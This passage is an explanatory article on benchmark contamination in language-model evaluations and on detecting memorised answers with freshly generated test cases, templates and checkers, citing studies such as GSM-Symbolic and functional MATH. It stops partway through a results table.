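# Using freshly generated test cases to detect memorised answers in model evaluations

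## What is benchmark contamination, and how is it usually found?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH has 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to write code that resolves 500 bug reports and feature requests from real software projects. Developers publish the percentage a new language model gets right, and readers take it as a measure of how good the model is at mathematics or programming.

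That reading assumes the questions are new to the model. Keeping training data and test data apart is an old principle of machine learning, and it was easy to follow when both were small files on a researcher's disk. Language models now learn from a large part of the public web, where most benchmarks are also posted. *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard the separation has become. Contamination is the presence in the training data of a benchmark's test items, or of material close enough to them to raise the score. A memorised answer is a correct output that the model recalls from training on that item instead of working it out from the question.

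A score alone can't distinguish memorised answers from calculated ones, because both earn the same mark. Asking the model to show its working is only a limited check, because the MATH benchmark includes full written solutions, which a model can also memorise. Finding out where a correct answer came from requires other evidence: the training data, the model's behaviour when given the exact text of the question, or its score on other questions.

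### How test items get into training data

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and looked at where copies of benchmark questions appeared. Some benchmarks took their questions from the web, as with AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition. Online quizzes and later benchmarks also reuse questions from earlier benchmarks, as happened with GSM8K, and blog posts and papers quote questions as examples. Other benchmark entries match text on another site by coincidence, as happened with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For 58% to 83% of the heavily matched items, depending on the body of text, the question appeared together with its correct answer in benchmark format.

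Evaluation data can enter a model's training through the web crawl, but Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) note in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* that it can also enter during later fine-tuning, when developers train on smaller and more selective datasets.

Benchmark authors have tried to keep their items out of training data by placing a canary string, a unique and meaningless sequence of characters, in every file so that developers can find the files and drop them. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works only if developers do the filtering. A LessWrong post, *reasons to care about canary strings*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the canary string of BIG-bench, an older collection of tasks. Some text containing the string was therefore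 in their training data, though not necessarily the test items, since blog posts about evaluation also contain it.

### Copies, rewordings and practice

Suppose a benchmark contains this question: "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" The answer is 26.

A verbatim copy of a test question is the same text somewhere in the training data. A reworded copy of the baker question might read: "Eight rolls fit on a tray. After baking a dozen trays and selling seventy rolls, how many does the shop still have?" This shares no long phrase with the original, but the problem and the answer are the same, which makes it a semantic duplicate. Training data may also contain different problems of the same kind, such as: "A farmer packs 9 crates of 15 apples and gives away 40. How many remain?" The answer here is 95, and a model that gets the baker question right after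 practising on thousands of problems like this one has learned something about arithmetic.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this last case "training on the test task" and says it is not malpractice. It still makes models hard to compare, because one developer may have trained its model on word problems when another has not.

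Rewording and practice are harder to separate than the baker example suggests. Chen and colleagues count lightly altered copies as contamination but acknowledge that this is debated, because it is hard to tell whether a model that solves an altered copy is recalling or reasoning. Cheng and colleagues report that some researchers also include translations into another language. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds exposure to a solution template and repeated public discussion of a benchmark, each of which may affect scores differently.

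### Looking for exposure

The most direct method is to search the training text. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 8 to 13 words, depending on the length of the benchmark's items. For Llama 2, Meta looked for shared runs of more than 10 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) and graded each item by how much of it matched. Xu and colleagues use a similar method, sliding a 50-character window along each question one word at a time and computing the share of windows that occur in the corpus. They call an item clean if that share is below 20% and dirty if it is 80% or more. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for five benchmarks in four public bodies of text.

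| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl 2025-05 | Common Crawl 2025-08 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

The last two columns come from crawls in the same few months of 2025, but their rates for SQuAD differ by a factor of twelve. A benchmark's contamination rate therefore depends on which corpus is checked. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can compute that rate, because the training data is private. The 10% for AIME is three problems.

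Exact search also often misses questions that have been slightly reworded. Developers who hold the data can check more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 evaluation items that looks for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is manageable for 1,535 tasks but much harder for a web crawl.

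An auditor without access to the training data can examine the model's probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and therefore to any passage of text, and training raises the probability of passages in the training set. A test item with an unusually high probability may therefore have been in the training set. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the simplest versions of this test, which flag text whose loss or perplexity is below a threshold. Both measures fall as probability rises. The threshold is hard to set because a plain sentence is probable whether or not the model was trained on it, and training on a passage once among trillions of words may hardly change its probability.

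Newer tests pool weak signals over many items and compare the benchmark with similar text known to be unseen by the model. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three recent methods on 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 checks, or 60%. The best method, LLM Dataset Inference, needs an unseen reference set drawn from the same distribution as the benchmark. Where the two sets differed in style or content, it wrongly reported the difference as exposure. Another method, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model other items from the same benchmark makes an item more probable, on the assumption that this stops helping once the model has been trained on the material. It gave high contamination scores to both the training half and the held-out half.

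One probability test needs no reference set. It compares the probability a model assigns to the whole benchmark in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled orders. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) credits the test to Oren and colleagues. The published order is usually arbitrary, so a model that assigns it a higher probability has probably been trained on the benchmark file. The test would miss contamination in a model trained on the same questions scattered across many web pages.

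A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because the benchmark may have too few items for contamination to be detected. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) estimates how many are needed. For an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate, the number is roughly (2.486 / αe)², where α is the fraction of the benchmark that the model saw and e is the distance between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. If a tenth of the items leaked and e is 0.5, that comes to about 2,470 items. MATH has enough items for that, but AIME has far too few. The formula is an approximation, and Shihab and colleagues found it unreliable for small samples. They also planted benchmark items in the training data of a small model and found that verbatim copies left a stronger trace than paraphrases did.

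The third technique needs only a prompt, in which the auditor gives the model part of an item and asks for the rest. Deng and colleagues describe a variant for multiple-choice questions in which the auditor hides one of the wrong options. Even a model that can work out the right answer has no way to derive the exact wording of a wrong one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a contamination test in which GPT-5 questioned three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed them. In its examples, GPT-5.2 produced the human programmers' code change from a task number and a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both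 the description and the fix from the task number alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Recitation on that scale is hard to explain unless the model has seen the test. Failure to recite is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. OpenAI compares the situation to students who see an exam in advance, who may not memorise the answers but will do better than students who did not see it. Even successful recitation doesn't show how much the exposure raised the model's score.

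### Measuring the effect instead

Another approach tests the model on new questions instead of examining its training data, so it works on any model that accepts questions. A fresh item is a test case generated after the model was trained, or drawn from so large a range of possibilities that the model is very unlikely to have seen it. The gap is the accuracy on original items minus the accuracy on fresh ones. If a model answers 90% of the original word problems and 70% of equally hard fresh ones, something other than skill at word problems is probably contributing to the 90%.

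Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its effect, as a score that is too high, relative to other models, to carry over to a similar benchmark. What the test can find therefore depends on which benchmarks count as similar. A model may do worse when the same items are reworded, which Dekoninck et al. regard as the worst case. It may instead handle rewording but do worse on new items of the same type, or do worse only on a different benchmark for the same task.

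They also correct for differences in difficulty between the benchmarks. In their example, a model scores 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on the reference benchmark, a gap of 12 points. But other models score much lower on the original than on the reference, and based on their results, a model that gets 60% on the reference should get about 37% on the original. The model's score on the original is therefore 35 points higher than expected.

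This approach measures the effect of exposure to test items, not exposure itself. A model may have seen every item, gained nothing from it, and show no gap. A gap can also appear when the model has seen none of the items. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that moving from an older coding benchmark to a newer one changes the tasks as well as their age, so the difference in score does not isolate memorisation.

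### How many copies does it take?

Whether exposure to test data raises a model's score depends on how much of it the model saw. In an experiment published in January 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues controlled this amount directly. They trained language models from scratch on educational web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set and its solutions. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ran from 0 through 1, 3, 10, 32 and so on up to 3,162, with a separate model for each combination. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and copies of MATH replaced ordinary text so that adding them did not change the total.

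Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, the score jumped to its maximum. Those copies contained 140 million tokens, a large share of the training data. They made up 2% of the data for the largest model and about a fifth for the smallest.

The researchers then reworded the questions or changed the numbers in them, and the scores of every contaminated model they report fell back to roughly zero. The models had learned the text of the solutions but no mathematics they could use elsewhere. A comparison with fresh items should expose this pattern.

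The probabilities shifted at much lower doses than the scores did. For almost all the models, a single copy of the test set was enough to push the loss on it below the floor that Schaeffer and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from small models, for clean training with unlimited computing power. At that dose, a probability test would have a signal to detect even though the score had barely changed.

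Recall also weakened when models chose their words with enough randomness. At sampling temperature 0, a model always outputs the most probable next token. At temperature 1, it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, to the level of models that had never seen the test.

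Raising the temperature reduced accuracy more on longer solutions, since each token is another chance to depart from the memorised text. A model with a 99% chance of reproducing each token correctly would recite a full 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token one less than 2% of the time. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% at 400 tokens. At low temperatures, heavily contaminated models recited long solutions almost as well as short ones.

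The more of a solution a model has already recited, the more likely it is to get the next token right. Schaeffer and colleagues fit the loss at token t as E + A·t^(−α). When E is above zero, the chance of reciting a whole solution shrinks exponentially with its length. When E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If α is instead above 1, the losses add up to a finite total, so the chance levels off above zero however long the solution is. Raising the temperature lowers the effective α, which can bring it back to 1 or below.

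Later training on more fresh text diluted the copies and weakened their effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the loss on the test problems for models with fewer than 10 copies but raised it for models with more, apparently because these models were forgetting what they had memorised.

These results come from one benchmark and from models of at most 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The threshold of 100 copies may well be different for a large model. More importantly, these models could do almost no mathematics, so any success on MATH had to be recall. A frontier model can solve many of the same problems without having memorised the answers, so its score mixes recall and problem-solving in proportions that could not be measured in this experiment.

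## How is a fresh test case made and its answer checked?

To tell whether a model is recalling an answer or solving the problem, an evaluator needs questions the model has not seen and a way to mark its answers without a published key. A specification provides both. Its written rules define the inputs a question may use, the conditions those inputs must meet together, and the checker, a program that decides whether an output is correct.

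In a list-sorting task, the allowed inputs might be lists of up to 50 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, with no number repeated. The checker tests two properties, which are statements that must be true of the output for every allowed input. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same numbers as the input. If the checker tested only the order, a model could pass every test by answering "1, 2, 3". A program can generate a new list for each test, and nobody has to sort it beforehand.

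### Where the method comes from

Programmers have tested software this way for decades. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool for property-based testing of Haskell programs. The programmer writes down properties the program should have, and the tool tries each one on 100 random inputs and prints any input that breaks it. For example, reversing two lists joined end to end must give the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. If the programmer gets that order wrong in the property, QuickCheck soon finds a counterexample, such as the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

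A property can hold for every correct program and still rule out few incorrect ones. For example, reversing a list twice must give back the original list, but a program that returns the list unchanged also passes that test.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses a different problem, which is that the right output is often unknown. The method derives a new test from an old one and checks the relation between the two outputs. For example, a program might report that the shortest route between two points in a large network has length 34. If every link works in both directions, the shortest route back must have the same length. If the program gives a different length for the route back, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

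Tests that a program has already passed are a useful starting point for new ones, because a faulty method can still produce a correct output. For example, a search program with a bug correctly finds 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. When it searches for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, it reports that neither is in the list. In the same way, asking a model a closely related question can expose a memorised answer.

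De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, used this method to look for memorisation. They rewrote faulty Java functions without changing what the code does, for instance by renaming variables or restructuring loops, and had seven models repair both versions. On Defects4J, a widely used collection of 854 bugs, the average success rate fell by between 4.1% (GPT-4o) and 15.98% (Llama 3.1) on the rewritten versions. The drops correlated with the probability the models assigned to the original code, which is itself a possible sign that they had seen it in training. However, the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a transformed case can still look enough like the original for memorised material to help.

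*Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models* (Eniser, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2023) combpines random inputs and metamorphic relations in a single specification language for testing machine learning models. Each specification has a precondition on the input, a few lines of code that call the model, and a postcondition on the output. Some properties concern a single output, such as the requirement that if a Java program and its C++ translation both compile, they must return the same values. Others relate two outputs. For example, renaming a parameter in the Java program must not change what its translation returns. Testing four models against 38 properties turned up thousands of violations.

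### A template, worked through

A template turns one question into many by replacing its names and numbers with variables. It also includes conditions on the variables' values and a formula for the answer. GSM-Symbolic, for instance, is a set of templates made from GSM8K questions. Suppose a public benchmark contains this item: "Mia has 4 boxes of 6 pencils. She gives 4 pencils away and shares the rest equally among 5 friends. How many does each friend get?" The answer is (4 × 6 − 4) / 5 = 4.

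In the template, Mia has n boxes of k pencils, gives g away and shares the rest among f friends, so each friend gets (nk − g) / f. Here g must be less than nk so that Mia has pencils left to share, and f must divide nk − g so that each friend gets a whole number of them. The values n = 7, k = 8, g = 2 and f = 6 meet both conditions and give (56 − 2) / 6 = 9. A model that replies with the old answer, 4, from memory gets the question wrong.

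If n runs from 4 to 13, k from 6 to 15, g from 1 to 20 and f from 2 to 10, the template has 10 × 10 × 20 × 9 = 18,000 combinations of values. The smallest possible nk is 24, so g is always small enough, but only 3,795 of the combinations divide evenly and give usable questions. If the program that draws the values, called the generator, is equally likely to pick any of these, it reproduces the original item about once in 3,795 draws. A model that always answered 4 would be right on 100 of the questions, or 2.6%.

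With 50 names and 20 kinds of object, the template yields almost 3.8 million different texts but only 3,795 different calculations, because changing the words doesn't change the arithmetic. A developer who trained a model on questions from the same template could easily cover all the calculations. The solution to every question is also to multiply, subtract and then divide, so a model that learned those steps from the original item will do well on the fresh ones. The template can therefore expose a memorised answer, but it can't show whether the model would have found the method by itself.

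The simplest generator draws all four numbers at random and discards any combination that breaks a condition. This changes the mix of questions, because half of all whole numbers are divisible by 2 but only a tenth by 10, so questions with many friends are much more likely to be discarded. The table shows how many of the 2,000 combinations for each number of friends are kept.

| Friends (f) | Valid combinations out of 2,000 | Share of accepted questions |
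| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,000 | 26.4% |
| 3 | 642 | 16.9% |
| 4 | 500 | 13.2% |
| 5 | 400 | 10.5% |
| 6 | 321 | 8.5% |
| 7 | 272 | 7.2% |
| 8 | 246 | 6.5% |
| 9 | 214 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 200 | 5.3% |

Without the condition, each number of friends would appear in 11.1% of questions, and the average would be 6. Rejection lowers the average to 4.65. If dividing by 2 is easier than dividing by 7, the fresh test is easier than its ranges suggest. A wider range for g would also shift the other numbers. If Mia could give away up to 100 pencils, the condition that g is less than nk would mostly discard questions with few pencils, raising the typical n and k.

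Claessen and Hughes saw the same effect when they tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, using random lists and discarding those that were not in order. A list with no elements or one is always in order, but a list of two is in order only half the time, and longer lists rarely are. In one run of 100 tests, 81 used a list with at most one element, and none used a list longer than five. As they point out, it is easy to write a faulty insertion function that works on lists that short. They solved the problem by writing a generator that builds ordered lists directly.

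A similar fix works for the pencil template. The generator draws f, n and k first, then picks g from the values between 1 and 20 that leave a multiple of f. There are always at least two such values, so every number of friends comes up equally often. The drawback is that any particular question with ten friends is five times as likely as any particular question with two. Every way of drawing the numbers makes some values or questions more likely than others, so an evaluator comparing fresh items with a benchmark should also compare the sizes of the numbers in each.

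### Ways to check an answer

The checker for the pencil question computes the answer from the formula and compares it with the model's. That works if the question has a single right answer and someone can write a program to find it.

Other problems have several right answers, or are hard to solve but easy to check. A program can mark a completed sudoku without solving it, by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the digits printed in the puzzle are unchanged. It can check a proposed solution to a system of equations by putting the values back into the equations. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a method for producing training problems in which each question comes with a checker instead of a reference answer, because many problems have more than one valid solution.

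*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) checks some answers by applying them to the problem. Its problems consist of claims, rules that support the claims, and counterarguments that may defeat them. In one task, the model has to change the rules or facts so that a claim that currently stands no longer does. Software applies the proposed change, recomputes which claims stand, and accepts any change with the required effect, whereas checking against a stored answer would wrongly reject most valid changes.

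Some solutions can be only partly checked. Given a proposed shortest route, a program can quickly confirm that each link exists and that the lengths add up, but not that no other route is shorter. Chen, Cheung and Yiu describe a similar limit in an older technique, the program checkers of the computer scientist Manuel Blum, which reject only wrong outputs but may fail to reject some of them.

A relation between two outputs can help check answers when there is no formula. If Mia has twice as many boxes and gives away twice as many pencils, each friend must get twice as many. The original item, with 4 boxes and 4 pencils given away, has the answer 4, so the answer with 8 boxes and 8 pencils given away must be 8. A model that recalls 4 for the original but can't do the calculation will probably fail on the doubled version. But this check misses consistent mistakes. A model that doesn't divide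 by the number of friends would pass with answers of 20 and 40.

Checkers can also contain errors. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited their collection of 50 generators along with several others and found subtle mismatches between the generated problem, the wording of the question, the target answer and the scoring.

### Building problems from nothing

A template reuses the structure of an existing question. A generator can also build a problem from scratch, by drawing a random graph or laying out a new puzzle, so that the solution steps vary as well as the numbers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides a library of more than 100 such generators, with their checkers, covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other areas. These generators usually take a random seed, a number that fixes all their random choices, so two laboratories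 can use the same seed to get the same test or change it to get a new one.

A problem generated from scratch may have no solution or be trivial, so ArgGYM's generators work in two stages. A program first constructs a candidate problem, then further checks establish whether it requires the kind of reasoning the task is about and which claims stand. The generators reject candidates that fail, which can skew the mix of problems, as with the pencils. Because the test relies on software to compute the right answers, Deveci and colleagues compared that software with a second, independently written program. The two agreed on the status of every claim in all 11,400 cases checked.

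ArgGYM also includes a frozen set of 1,440 problems so that everyone can compare models on the same items. Like any public benchmark, this set will become less useful as its problems enter training data, but the generators can produce a new one.

Generators usually have settings for difficulty. In Reasoning Gym, some parameters change how hard a problem is, such as the number of nodes in a graph, and others change only how it looks, such as the names of variables. *Reasoning Core* (2026), an earlier paper with the same title as the audit, describes a collection in which each generator has a single difficulty setting that can take any value. When a quantity must be a whole number, the program rounds up or down at random, so a setting of 3.4 variables would produce three variables in 60% of problems and four in the rest.

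These settings can matter more than the choice of model. When Stojanovski and colleagues switched from easy to hard settings, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 71.9% on code and 33.8% on graph problems. A score on generated problems is therefore hard to interpret without the settings, and comparing it with a score on a fixed benchmark is even less informative unless the two tests are equally hard. Level numbers don't guarantee equal difficulty between tests. Deveci and colleagues describe ArgGYM's 15 levels as increasingly rich in structure, not as calibrated steps in difficulty. Later levels do tend to be harder, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 57.5% of the problems in the first five levels and 35.0% in the last five.

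Generators can also produce test cases much larger than a word problem. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, November 2026) has language models read, repair and write the weights (the numbers that determine how a network behaves) of other neural networks. A model could have memorised where a particular feature sits in a well-known network, so the benchmark's generator produces networks from a new seed and then reorders or rotates their internal dimensions. The altered network computes the same function, but a memorised position no longer helps.

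WeightBench also uses a formula to set difficulty. The quantity that makes a task hard grows as v(L) = v₀ × r^L, where L is the level, v₀ a starting value and r the growth factor. In a task about finding neurons that never become active, the model has to trace the logic through 3 hidden layers at level 1 and 9 at level 2. The formula gives 27 layers for level 3, but the current maximum is 24.

Marasini and colleagues used seed 0 and the default difficulty for all the runs they report, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 0.535 out of 1 comes from one fixed set of tasks. They don't establish how much the score would change with another seed. The code is public, so anyone can look up or regenerate the same tasks, and future models may train on them. Evaluators would need to generate new tasks to guard against this.

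### Questions about a game the model has just played

*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds its questions from material that doesn't exist until the test begins. It measures how well an AI agent remembers its own actions. The agent plays either a text adventure or Crafter, a survival game with pictures, while a program logs every step. Small programs called templates then pick moments from the log and write questions about them, such as how many wooden swords the agent had at step 120, or in which direction the nearest lake lay at step 103. Each template also computes the answer from the game's own records, which include information the agent never saw, such as the full map.

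Every template has conditions that make its question answerable. EMemBench sometimes breaks them on purpose, for example by asking when the agent first collected a diamond when it never found one. The correct reply is that the question has no answer. One game yields about 80 questions, with at most two from each template. The program can also reword questions after it has computed the answers, and it discards any rewording that changes a number or a game term.

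An agent can't have memorised the answers, because they depend on moves it has only just made. For the same reason, two agents rarely face the same questions. The test also isn't equally hard for both, because longer games leave more to remember. Agents using Mem0, a memory system, averaged 44.4% accuracy in games that ended early and 29.2% in games that reached the 200-step limit. An agent that plays badly and dies early may therefore get an easier memory test.

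Li and colleagues offer two remedies. One restricts the questions to the first part of the game, for example steps 1 to 50. The other gives every agent the same log, from a game played by GPT-4.1, and asks the same questions about it. The shared log makes comparison fairer but the test less fresh, because the logs and questions are public and later models can train on them.

The scores also vary with chance events in the games. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was up to 4.5 percentage points, far more than the gap between the two best results on text games, 51.9% and 51.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that their design reduces contamination but does not eliminate it, because the templates stay the same and a model could learn the patterns they produce.

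### Items written by a language model

Formulas, puzzles and game logs cover only some of what people want to test. No short program can generate good questions about corporate finance and compute the answers. A language model can write both the questions and the answer key, but the key may be wrong.

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, tried to make the answer key more reliable by having a model write the solution before the question, reversing the usual order. In their system, FLAME, Gemini 3.1 Pro starts from a textbook chapter and constructs a solution in which each step applies a concept from the chapter to an earlier result. It then writes a multiple-choice question to fit that solution. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps, which is easier than solving the question from scratch. The system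 sends faulty questions back for repair and drops those that keep failing. The 1,854 questions, on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance, cost $515 to produce.

Checking them was slower. Two experts spent 118 hours on a few hundred questions, solving each one independently before looking at the answer key. In the random samples, they found 3 wrong answers among 100 machine learning questions, none among 80 in corporate finance and none among 22 in personal finance. Islam and colleagues cite error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, two benchmarks compiled by people. The personal finance result is weak evidence because even if 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, a sample of 22 would contain no errors about one time in ten.

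The experts also examined questions that at least one of the two strongest models had got wrong, since a strong model that disagrees with the answer key may be right. They found one wrong answer key among 15 such questions in machine learning, none among 47 in corporate finance and one among 26 in personal finance, so most of the models' errors were real.

To test whether FLAME's questions were fresh, Islam and colleagues hid a wrong answer option and asked a model to supply it. Three frontier models succeeded much less often on FLAME's questions than on older benchmarks. Their occasional successes on FLAME can't be due to memory if the questions are new. Islam and colleagues suspect that the answer options sometimes follow a pattern that a model can continue. Some of the successes on older benchmarks may have the same cause, so the technique could overstate how much a model has memorised.

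FLAME has another weakness that templates do not share. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, and both were also among the 12 models tested. A model might do better on questions written in its own style, or on questions that were kept because it could follow the solution.

Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of bias in *DevBench*, their benchmark of how well models complete unfinished code. Three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) each wrote 684 candidate items from the same prompts. Of the 2,052 candidates, 89 failed automatic checks, 41 were too similar to items in public benchmarks, and human reviewers rejected 122. The remaining 1,800 were split almost equally among the three models.

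Nine newer models then took the test. Kumarappan and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a model solves an item, based on which model is answering, which company's model wrote the item, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the code. They used it to check whether models were more likely to solve items written by a model from their own company. The effect was small and not statistically significant. They also ranked the nine models separately on the items written by each authoring model, and the rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.91 between any two.

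So it made little difference here which company's model wrote the questions. However, all three models that wrote questions were older than the models that took the test, so the result doesn't cover a model answering questions it wrote itself, as happened with FLAME. The comparison also couldn't detect a bias shared by all three question-writing models. If language models find code by other language models easier than code by people, every DevBench score would be too high, but the rankings would still agree. Kumarappan and colleagues acknowledge that using several models to write the questions can't remove this risk, because the training data of modern code models overlaps heavily.

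### Collecting new questions instead

Instead of generating questions, evaluators can collect ones that people published after a model's training data ended, such as problems from the latest mathematics competition or recent bug reports. These are real tasks and vary in ways that a template's author wouldn't think of, but they stay fresh only until the next training run.

GitBug-Java, the second set of bugs in the study by De Koning and colleagues, shows how quickly this happens. Its bugs date from January to October 2023 and were chosen because they were too recent for the models of the time to have trained on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the seven models in the study, came out in early 2025. By then the newest bug was more than a year old, and the fixes had been public long enough to enter a training set. The rewrites lowered scores less on GitBug-Java than on the older Defects4J, which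 is consistent with less memorisation, but the bugs' dates no longer ruled it out.

A recent date doesn't guarantee that a test case is new to the model, even when the case is first used. Bug fixes and test cases often circulate in several copies, on blogs and in other projects, and a new competition problem may closely resemble an old one. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which regularly gathers new text and measures how well models predict it, cites earlier work on contamination as evidence that recent publication alone doesn't make a test set clean.

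Comparing models over time is harder still. A question published after last year's model was trained may already be in this year's training data, so a fair comparison needs questions newer than both models, and the evaluator has to rerun the older model on them. Each round of collection also takes considerable manual work. With a generator, the evaluator only has to choose a new seed, as long as no developer has trained on the generator itself.

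## What happened when known mathematics problems were turned into templates?

In 2024, two groups of researchers turned problems from MATH and GSM8K into templates, and both found that most models did worse on the new versions. Their studies are still the best-known uses of the method, and later researchers have tried it on harder problems.

### MATH as a set of programs

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava et al., 2024) converted 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into programs. In each program, one function draws values using a random seed, another puts them into the question text, and the third calculates the answer.

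One problem asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are shuffled. In a word of n letters, the two E's are adjacent with probability 2/n, so the answer is (n − 2)/n, or 5/7 for SIXTEEN. The program replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of 6 to 16 letters containing two E's. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

Srivastava and colleagues call a full set of questions generated from one seed a snapshot. They published three snapshots and kept the programs private. A problem counts as solved only if the model gets the original and all three new versions right, and the share of problems solved in this way is the functional accuracy. The "reasoning gap" is the percentage decrease from the ordinary (static) accuracy:

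reasoning gap = 100 × (static accuracy − functional accuracy) / static accuracy

GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original problems (25.98%) and solved 541 in all four versions (10.82%). The difference of about 15 percentage points is 58.35% of its original score, and this percentage is its reasoning gap. It was the smallest gap of any model tested, and the largest was 80.31%. Of the 541 problems GPT-4 solved in all four versions, 239 were ones that the researchers could not vary, so the versions were identical. Without those 239, its gap would be about 72%.

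The measure can only show a loss, because a problem that a model gets wrong in the original but solves in a snapshot adds nothing to its score. Suppose a model has memorised no answers and solves any version of any problem four times out of five. Its static accuracy is 80%, but it gets all four versions of a problem right only 41% of the time, which gives a reasoning gap of 49%. Repeated testing doesn't explain most of the reported gaps, however, because they were already close to their final size with a single snapshot.

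The models also had to answer without chain-of-thought prompting, the now standard practice of having a model write out its working first. Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompting to shrink the gaps.

Some of the new versions were also much harder than the originals. One MATH problem asks for the probability that the product of two spinners labelled with small numbers is an even two-digit number. GPT-4 solved it, but on all three new versions it replied that it had no solution. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that its original success was spurious. But the program they print for this problem can generate five-digit labels and ask about ten-digit products. It can also list nine labels for a spinner that the text still says has four sections. A model that solved the original by reasoning could easily fail on such a version.

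Matching a mistake in the answer key seems to be better evidence of memorisation, but it is not conclusive. For the equation √(3x + 6) = x + 2, the MATH key gives only the solution 1, although −2 also works. Srivastava and colleagues found models whose answers matched faulty keys like this one, and the matches disappeared on corrected versions with new values. However, a model could make the same mistake without having seen the key, because dividing both sides by √(x + 2) loses the second solution.

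### A hundred grade-school templates

In October 2024, researchers at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a larger study using easier problems. They turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates and generated 50 variants of each. The 5,000 variants form 50 sets, each with one version of every question, so a model gets 50 scores that can be compared with its score on the 100 originals.

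The researchers checked the templates for errors in several ways. A program confirmed that none of the original values remained in the template text, that those values met the template's conditions, and that they gave the original answer. The researchers also read 10 random variants of each template and, after testing the models, rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

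The study covered 25 models, from small open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight solved examples, and the models wrote out their working. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
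| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
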